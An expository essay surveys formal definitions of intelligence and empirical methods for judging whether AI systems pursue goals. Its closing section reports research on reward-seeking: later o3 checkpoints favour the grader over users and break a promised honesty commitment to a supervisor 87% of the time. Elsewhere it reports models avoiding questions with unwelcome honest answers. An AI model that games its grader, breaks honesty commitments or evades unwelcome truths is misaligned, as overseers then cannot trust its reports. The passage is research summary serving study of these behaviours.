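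*AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in earlier work, gets the highest possible score. It is an ideal rational agent with unlimited computing time. At each step, it considers every environment that fits what it has perceived so far, treats the simpler ones as more probable, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Universal intelligence gives sensible scores to some machines that cause problems for the textbook definition. A clock, perfectly rational by that definition, would do badly in any environment that calls for more than one response. IBM's Deep Blue also gets a very low score because, although it plays superb chess, it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

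They handle an agent that pursues a different goal less well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises expected reward and therefore gets the lowest possible score. Like the cleaning robot whose decision stage a technician wired backwards, the twin predicts and plans as well as AIXI does, yet it ranks below an agent that acts at random. Anyone watching the twin would soon notice that it avoids reward too reliably for this to be an accident, so it is not covered by Legg and Hutter's argument that the intelligence of an agent with no objective would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The measure therefore captures skill in pursuing the tester's goal, which is narrower than skill in pursuing goals in general.

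### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to measure complexity, Legg and Hutter have to pick a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. On another machine, describing the second environment in the table might take 3 bits instead of 2, which would lower its weight from 1/4 to 1/8. Agent A would then score 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.50, and agent B would score 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.45. A would now rank above B, although both agents behave as before and collect the same rewards.

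The choice of machine matters more in this sum than it does for many other purposes. Any such machine can simulate any other with a fixed number of extra bits, and twenty extra bits are negligible in the description of a long file. In this sum, each extra bit halves a weight, so twenty bits can divide it by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can alter the ranking, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple.

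Leike and Hutter prove that without some such restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large. They construct a reference machine that gives a lot of weight to an environment where an agent gets ordinary rewards until it breaks a particular rule, and nothing from then on. An AIXI that uses this machine to assign probabilities will follow the rule, however foolish, as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. This AIXI can score close to the minimum when scored using an ordinary machine. They also show that almost any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes close to the top score on some machine.

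Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine be easy to translate to and from an ordinary one means choosing the ordinary one first. The result refutes the idea that universal intelligence is an objective quantity, like mass. It is a smaller problem for a practical test, whose designers could fix a sensible programming language in advance and publish their choice.

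*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a broader objection. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights, so even a perfectly natural reference machine would not answer the objection.

The score also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can work out the length of every environment's shortest description. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. A tester could generate environments at random, run the agent in each and weight the results. Legg and Hutter do not think a definition has to be a test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, though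 nobody can check a sequence for every pattern. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the formula as theory, but it would be little help to a judge who has to decide a case.

### Chollet's efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then a Google researcher, thinks that measuring a system's intelligence requires asking how it acquired its skills as well as what it can do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge to build in, can give a system any level of skill at a task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn, but a chess program may have no such ability. Its skill is evidence of its programmers' intelligence, much as the clock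 that resets itself in Australia is evidence of its designer's.

He therefore defines the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its *priors* (what it knew at the start), its *experience*, and how much the tasks require it to generalise. His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner receives situations from a task and feedback on its responses, and writes a "skill program" to handle them. An evaluation then tests the final skill program on new situations without further help from the learner. For example, a method for training neural networks to play games is a learner, and a network it has trained to play one game is a skill program.

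In simplified notation, the formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *G* ÷ (*P* + *E*)]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value people place on reaching it. *C* is a course of training that gets the learner to that level, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score. The remaining quantities are fractions of the shortest program that solves the task. *P* is the fraction that the learner's starting knowledge supplies, and *E* is the relevant new information it receives during training. *G* is the difficulty of generalising, which is the fraction supplied by neither the learner's starting knowledge nor the shortest program that was perfect in training.

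Suppose three robots all learn to clean a new flat equally well, and *ω*, *θ* and the probability of success are all 1. The first has *P* = 0.1, *E* = 0.3 and *G* = 0.4, so it scores 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. The second is the same except that it needs more practice, with *E* = 0.7, so it scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The manufacturer has given the third a floor plan, which raises *P* to 0.5 and leaves less to generalise, so that *G* = 0.2. It needs little practice, with *E* = 0.1, but scores only 0.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.33. The third robot is therefore the least intelligent by Chollet's measure, although the owner would probably prefer it because it cleans properly almost from the first day.

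Chollet concedes that skill is the right thing to measure when the only aim is to get a task done. His definition is for people who want machines that can handle situations their makers did not plan for. It deals well with ready-made tables of actions, which count as rational under the textbook definition. Leike and Hutter show that a program could get arbitrarily close to the top score for universal intelligence by storing enough of AIXI's early actions in a table. By Chollet's formula, a table that already contains the solution scores close to zero because it has almost nothing left to generalise.

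Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. A program that has to label points on a line might learn that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than 0". If the next point is −0.1 and the right label is "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Preparing for the unexpected often means keeping information that there was no reason to keep based on the past. The example is a fair warning against equating good learning with the shortest summary of the past, though it does not refute Occam's razor, which is about what to expect on average.

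This definition still includes goals. Every task has a rule for scoring responses, and Chollet assumes that the learner's goal is to produce skill programs that score well, though he does not try to explain why it would have that goal. He thinks that measuring intelligence by goals achieved fails to account for how much help the system had.

He also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He thinks any measure of intelligence needs a range of tasks, and the only range we can currently assess in a meaningful way is tasks that matter to people. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of grid puzzles that assume only the basic knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, goal-seeking agents, small numbers and simple geometry. These puzzles have to stand in for the formula, which, like universal intelligence, cannot be calculated exactly because it relies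 on the lengths of shortest programs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, warns that such a test may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

It is unclear how Chollet's division applies to a language model. The finished model looks like a skill program, which would put the intelligence in the training process. But if someone invents a card game and gives the model the rules, it may play reasonably well. In that case the model itself seems to be the learner, and everything it absorbed in training belongs to its priors.

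### Wang's adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Wang agrees with Chollet that a fixed skill is not intelligence, but he focuses on the conditions a system works under, whereas Chollet measures how efficiently it learns. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be *finite*, with limited speed and memory to manage. It must work in *real time*, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also be *open*, with no restrictions on the content of what it may learn or have to do.

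A robot vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed route is finite but hardly open. To meet Wang's conditions, it would have to cope if its owner interrupted it while it was cleaning the kitchen and asked it to look for a lost earring before a taxi came in five minutes. It would have no ready-made procedure and no time to search everywhere, so it would have to use what it had learned about the flat to decide where to look.

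Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adjust, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a robot learns that the hall is always muddy after football practice on Mondays and starts cleaning it on Monday evenings. When the season ends, it wastes a few runs. It still adapted in Wang's sense, because its past experience supported the change. Russell and Norvig similarly judge a choice by what the agent knew at the time.

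Wang disagrees with them about machines that never change. He considers the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. By his definition, a minimax chess program therefore has no intelligence, however well it plays. He admits that a fixed program can be simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, so the more intelligent machine is not always the better choice.

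Wang's definition does not mention a goal, though a system with tasks to carry out clearly has something to aim at. He thinks that defining intelligence by goals achieved ignores the scarcity of resources. He objects to exhaustive checking, and AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, compares every possibility. Legg and Hutter, who quote an earlier version of his definition, reply that limits on resources are "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. They argue that the limits are superfluous if every real system has them anyway, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

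The example of the powerful computer challenges Wang's definition, but the example of the rat doesn't really, because he doesn't divide ability by brain size. If a machine could cure diseases and prove theorems by checking every possibility in an instant, few people would care that it had never been short of time. Wang can answer that such a machine is imaginary, and that engineers need a definition for machines that do run short of time. He calls the Legg-Hutter definition different from his own, but not wrong. He also considers his definition more demanding than bounded optimality, because his system has to put together new ways of solving problems under unpredictable time pressure.

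### The commentaries on Wang's definition

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's paper by about twenty researchers. *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) includes contributions from Chollet and Legg.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) think Wang has found a key mark of intelligence but gives too little weight to success. They describe two kinds of system that his definition might exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Bees, for example, navigate using landmarks, the position of the sun, polarised light when the sky is overcast, and a record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something extraordinary but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes dazzling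 symphonies but cannot reliably feed or clothe himself. They add that most of us are fragile geniuses, since few people could find food or build a shelter without the rest of society.

Wang's paper contains part of an answer. Wang says the shortage concerns a system's overall situation, so an intelligent system may well know everything it needs for some of its tasks. He also says the system's knowledge matters at the start of a problem, since anyone who has solved a problem evidently had enough by the end. The composer seems to count as intelligent on these terms, because nobody starts a symphony with a procedure for finishing it. The bee is a harder case. If its navigation is fixed, Wang would have to call it instinct, which would be consistent, but many biologists would find that an odd thing to say about such a sophisticated animal. Crosby and Shevlin also imagine an expert with ample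 knowledge in every field. Wang would have to say that this expert was no longer intelligent, which seems wrong.

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Peter Stone (2020) accepts Wang's definition as one among many but wants the field to remain a "big tent". He prefers the definition he and his colleagues gave in the 2016 Stanford report, which describes AI as a science and a set of computing technologies inspired by the ways people sense, learn, reason and act. He also argues that Wang's definition is not exact by itself, because readers only learn what "insufficient" means from the two and a half pages of explanation that follow.

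The point about exactness is fair, and exactness is one of Wang's own criteria. On breadth, Wang and Stone are partly discussing different things. Wang argues that a single project needs one main aim, because imitating the brain and solving practical problems require different design decisions. Stone is describing a whole field, which can easily contain both projects. They do disagree about whether the projects belong in one field, since Wang thinks they share the name "AI" mainly for historical reasons, whereas Stone thinks the field benefits from having them together.

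Kristinn Thórisson, the friendliest of these critics, considers Wang's definition the most important one so far. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, worries only that "adaptation" could also describe evolution, or even sand taking the shape of a bucket. He proposes "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the agent or somebody else can freely impose conditions on how it adapts. For example, one can ask an intelligent agent to do the dishes without breaking any, or to finish them before noon, but nobody can impose such conditions on evolution.

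Wang had already excluded evolution by limiting adaptation to changes within a single system's lifetime, though he does this in his explanation and not in the definition itself. Thórisson's amendment is more useful because it brings goals back into a definition that had left them unstated. He holds that intelligence requires the ability to create sensible goals and manage them by reasoning, where a goal is a set of conditions on what counts as an acceptable result. He therefore requires more than Russell and Norvig, whose agent can be perfectly rational with a goal that somebody else gave it and that it can never change.

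### Prediction and benefit

In January 2026, Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo made another attempt to find a definition that covers both people and machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the same four criteria as Wang to compare six candidates: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting well. Chen finds prediction the most promising, but notes that it does not explain how a prediction leads to useful behaviour. For example, someone who forecasts every storm correctly but never takes an umbrella seems to lack something. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

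Chen's definition is fairly close to rational choice, since an agent that maximises expected utility also needs to know how likely the outcomes are and to act on that knowledge for its own ends. "Benefit" requires a standard of what is good for the system, and the obvious standard is a goal or a utility function. The definition does make it easier to say what is impressive about a language model that only continues text. Such a model predicts extremely well, even if it is unclear what it would mean for the model to benefit.

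### What people now mean by general AI

Most public argument is now about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), and definitions of it rarely mention reward or adaptation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) surveys several of these definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable tasks, but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many count as "most". Expert surveys often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Some forecasters consider only AI's large-scale effects on the world.

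The charter and the expert surveys measure ability at paid work. This is somewhat related to achieving goals, because doing a job well usually means achieving what an employer wants. But they count only goals that somebody pays for, and they don't measure how a system acquired its skill. The forecasters' standard is closer to economic output, which depends on much besides the machine. A very capable system might have little effect on output because it was too expensive to run or a regulator had banned it.

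*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) measures the range of a system's abilities. It requires a system to match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and tests this with adapted versions of psychologists' tests in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. It gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. The models of the time, which were much weaker than current ones, did well in areas that depend on knowledge but very badly at storing new long-term memories. Because the score is a total across ten areas, strengths elsewhere can make up for that weakness. Wang would have to give it more weight, since a system that cannot keep what it learns has little to draw on when it adapts.

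Comparing machines with people again raises the problem of weights. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no precise meaning, because people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the results and no fixed budget of time and tools. Much as with the reference machine, agent B can beat agent A under one set of weights and lose under another, whether the weights come from a programming language or from a committee's view of which human abilities matter. A committee can at least explain its choice to the people affected. Its weights can also be useful without being precise, just as employers can compare job applicants without a formula.

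A more practical worry is who chooses the weights. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the models, and that these definitions tend to become tied to whatever a company's own model does best. It mentions Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who suggested that some current models may already have reached a kind of AGI and said that Claude can write code about as well as the company's top engineers. Even if that is accurate, someone starting from Chollet's definition would first want to know how much practice Claude needed to reach that level.

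## Deciding whether a system has a goal

Defining AI as choosing well for a goal requires a way to tell whether a system has one. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, disagreed about whether language models have goals. Sutton, citing McCarthy's definition, called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that language models have none. Patel replied that their goal is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton answered that this is not a goal because it "doesn't change the world" and the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts.

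Patel then mentioned mathematics, where a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad does seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that such models "can have a goal to find the proof" and that people in some way give it to them. He still thought mathematics was a special case, because in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

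### Goals in training and goals in use

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing different stages of a model's development and use. During *pretraining*, engineers adjust a model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next in a huge collection of text. Sutton is right about this stage, because the text already exists and predicting it well doesn't change it. Accuracy is the engineers' performance measure, but it doesn't follow that the finished model aims at it. Once somebody uses the model to write, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so its output does have effects. But pretraining never rewarded it for bringing about one effect rather than another.

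In *reinforcement learning*, engineers let the model attempt a task, score the result, and make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The score might depend on whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Outcomes now shape the model, but it is less clear what, if anything, the model ends up aiming at. It could be trying to write a working program, pass the tests or get a high score, or it could have picked up habits that tend to score well.

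A user's instruction gives the model a goal for one occasion. The model's next two hundred commands may all depend on the four words "Fix the login page." The next day, another user can ask the same model to take the page down.

### Why every behaviour maximises something

The mathematics of rational choice seems to offer a quick test: a system has a goal if it acts as though it were maximising a utility function. Unfortunately, every system passes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the argument to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. It takes five steps:

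1. Take any machine and write down its agent function, the table that pairs every percept sequence with an action.
2. Count a whole history as the outcome, meaning everything the machine perceives and does from start to finish.
3. Give a history a utility of 1 if every action in it matches the table, and 0 if any action doesn't.
4. The machine always follows its table, so every history it can produce has a utility of 1, and its expected utility is 1.
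5. No history has a utility above 1, so no other behaviour could do better. The machine therefore maximises expected utility.

Suppose a robot makes three turns, each to the left or the right, so that there are eight possible sequences. If it turns left, right, left, we can give that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, which makes the robot a perfect maximiser. The same method works for any other sequence. A machine that tosses coins to choose its actions has no fixed table of actions, but it also maximises a utility function that gives every history the same number, because all behaviour is then equally good.

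This means that saying a machine "maximises some utility function" doesn't rule out any behaviour. The function in the proof is also useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing everything the machine will do. None of this refutes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns consistent preferences over whatever one counts as an outcome.

### Narrowing what counts as a goal

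One remedy is to limit which outcomes utility can depend on. Suppose it may depend only on whether the hall floor is clean at the end of an hour. A robot cleans the hall when it starts in the kitchen and scatters dirt there when it starts in the bedroom, although it could do either from both rooms. If a clean floor has higher utility, the robot chooses wrongly when it starts in the bedroom, and if a dirty floor does, it chooses wrongly when it starts in the kitchen. Only a utility function that is indifferent between clean and dirty fits this behaviour, and we can reasonably refuse to call indifference a goal. Some behaviour therefore fails the test under this limit. The limit can't be absolute, though, because some legitimate goals concern how the result is achieved as well as the result itself, such as cleaning the hall without waking the baby.

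The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this treatment the *intentional stance*. By this test, the robot that turns left, right, left has no goal worth mentioning, because "it wants to turn left, right, left" helps us predict its behaviour no better than the list of turns does.

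Sutton adopted this idea in a 2016 essay. According to Matuschak in *Rich Sutton*, the essay defines a goal-seeking system as one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the switch and the wiring. Having a goal is therefore a relation between a system and an observer. Sutton repeated this point in a 2020 paper, according to mkschleg in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

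This is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel. Someone watching a coding agent will predict its next command far better by assuming that it is trying to make the tests pass than by studying billions of parameters, so the agent has a goal by Sutton's 2016 standard. That standard may well support him on a model that only continues text, since assuming that the model is trying to predict the next token gives an observer little help in predicting what it will bring about.

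A third remedy is to change the route and see whether the behaviour changes too. If somebody puts a chair between a robot and a dirty patch, a robot with the goal of reaching the patch should go round the chair, whereas one replaying a fixed series of movements will keep pushing against it. The dung beetle fails a similar test when it loses its ball of dung and still goes through the motions of plugging its nest.

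### Putting a number on the intentional stance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula. It defines *goal-directedness* as how well pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, and measures it by how much better one can predict that behaviour by assuming the system pursues the goal than by assuming it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. To predict the mouse, they consider hypothetical mice at every level of success in getting cheese, each as random as possible in other respects, and pick the one that fits best. Here that is a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The quality of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

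0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Predicting the mouse's direction by coin toss scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The prediction based on its goal scores 0.19 higher, and this difference is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and one that moves at random has 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements just as well. This treatment seems right for the cleaning robot with its decision stage wired backwards and for the version of AIXI that minimises reward, since both clearly act toward a goal.

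The formula does not solve the triviality problem by itself. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of candidate utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. If the set included every utility function over whole histories, any machine with a fixed table would get the top score, so a person still has to decide which candidates are reasonable.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that a mouse searching for cheese looks just like a mouse out for a walk if there is no cheese in the grid. A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese at all, one of its ingredients or an end to its hunger, and all of these goals predict the same run. With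 a second mouse, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

The missing cheese shows only that some situations are uninformative, and an experimenter can put the cheese back. Describing the goal is a real problem, because several goals will fit any finite set of tests. But people rarely need to know the exact goal. Suppose an owner wonders whether her cleaning robot's goal is a clean floor or just a camera image with no dirt in it. She can leave a dark cupboard open and see whether the robot parks inside, where its camera would show no dirt. She chooses which two goals to compare, but the answer depends on what the robot does.

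### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that misses the cheese may have no interest in it or may just have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

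In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set of three to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, though each measurement is typically off by up to 10%. Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. Suppose separate tests of the model's measuring skill imply that its towers could average 17 centimetres, but they average 16. Its goal-directedness is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves, which is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures less accurately but makes full use of its skill would score 1, even with a shorter tower.

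Everitt and colleagues tested eight models for goal-directedness in March and April 2025. One task was to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, one action in five went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia interrupted the work. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

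Those models are much weaker than today's, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is more durable, but it takes the goal as given. A model that worked hard toward a different goal would get a low score.

### Changing the route and looking inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move towards a goal square through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, with the whole grid in view. Its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. When they reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start with the goal, they found no statistically significant change in its performance. This is what one would expect if the goal's position, rather than a familiar layout, guided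 the model.

They then blocked the way with a locked door. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. This may be because keys in its training text nearly always opened something. The result suggests that the model was partly pursuing the goal and partly following a habit, which a yes-or-no answer would not capture.

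Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called *probes* to read information from the model's internal activations. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The activations held more information about the layout before the model reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this alone would not show that the map guided the moves. But the moves were broadly consistent with the map, which makes it harder to dismiss the goal as something the observer reads into the behaviour.

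### What success at many goals requires

Sutton also told Patel that language models have no real model of the world, because they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In the same year, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

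The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all in full view of the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. Somebody gives the agent goals made of up to *n* subgoals. Whatever the best possible agent's chance of success at a goal, this agent's chance is at least (1 − *δ*) times as high. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, then an outsider can recover an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

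√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If a door sticks half the time, *P* = 0.5. For an agent that is as good as possible at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to about 0.14. The limit falls as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have a good model if it can handle very long goals.

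In the proof, we offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, we might tell it to make the door stick either at most 20 times in 50 tries or more than 20 times, and see which it chooses. We then vary the number to find where its choice switches, which reveals how often it expects the door to stick. Decision theorists find an agent's utilities from its choices between lotteries in much the same way.

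Rodney Brooks built robots without a central model because he thought the world could serve as its own model. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that this approach has limits, although a model may be spread through a robot's behaviour even if its designer did not put one there. The theorem does not apply to agents that, like a thermostat, pursue only immediate results. Such an agent need not contain a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract one from its choices.

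The theorem implies that a system needs a world model to achieve many long goals, but not that a system with a world model has any goals. It also does not show that language models satisfy its assumptions, and a real office or software project is never fully observable.

### Consistent preferences in language models

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

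Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent. A model's preferences form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of all triples cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and tested the fitted utilities on choices they had held back, so this isn't the trivial kind of maximising. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

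It is doubtful that such rankings guide anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed the consistency in seven newer models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Blinded judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better entry in 76.8% of comparisons, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

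The experiment is a strong reason not to treat a ranking as a motive. It is weaker evidence on whether models act on preferences when they have to choose between actions, because many people would also write much the same essay whichever charity the sponsor supported. The models did respond to some consequences, writing worse entries when winning would fund something harmful.

Other critics question whether the rankings are stable or match behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences among countries change with the deployment setting, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that models' stated preferences often differ from what they do. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models' choices depend on the economic content of the options and not on irrelevant details of their presentation.

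*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by having 20 models carry out whatever they chose. Offered a long or short version of the same job, models picked the short one more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Some of these tendencies probably arose without anyone intending them, since nobody rewards a model for disliking alphabetical ordering. Still, these are tendencies in single choices, and a model could have them without organising its behaviour around them, just as a person can reliably prefer tea to coffee without planning any part of the day around getting tea.

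### Failures that follow no pattern

If a system consistently pursued the wrong goal, its failures should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by having models attempt the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is right. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice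 questions, they use a related formula based on probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, programming and safety tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were as scattered as those of smaller models, or more so. The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

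Critics replied that this measure does not capture coherence in the usual sense. Hägele and colleagues stress in a summary of the work that it concerns only what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.4, half from variance, and a better one has a total error of 0.01, nine-tenths from variance. The better model counts as far less coherent, although its answers scatter much less (a variance of 0.009 against 0.2). A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. Longer reasoning may also scatter answers simply because a long argument can make more of the wrong options look plausible.

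The critics are right about the word, but the finding is still evidence against assuming that a model that fails at a hard task must have been aiming at something else. It provides very little evidence about whether the model had a goal when it succeeded.

### Whose approval a model pursues

A model trained by reinforcement learning may aim at what its developers want or at the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. The two aims are hard to tell apart because a good grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what models believed.

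Højmark and colleagues took copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so a copy could not just imitate what it had read. If both copies write in the style they learned the grader rewards, the model is *reward-seeking* to that extent. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have worked less well, because models often recognise such a statement as a test. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

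They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between users, developers and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completed tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

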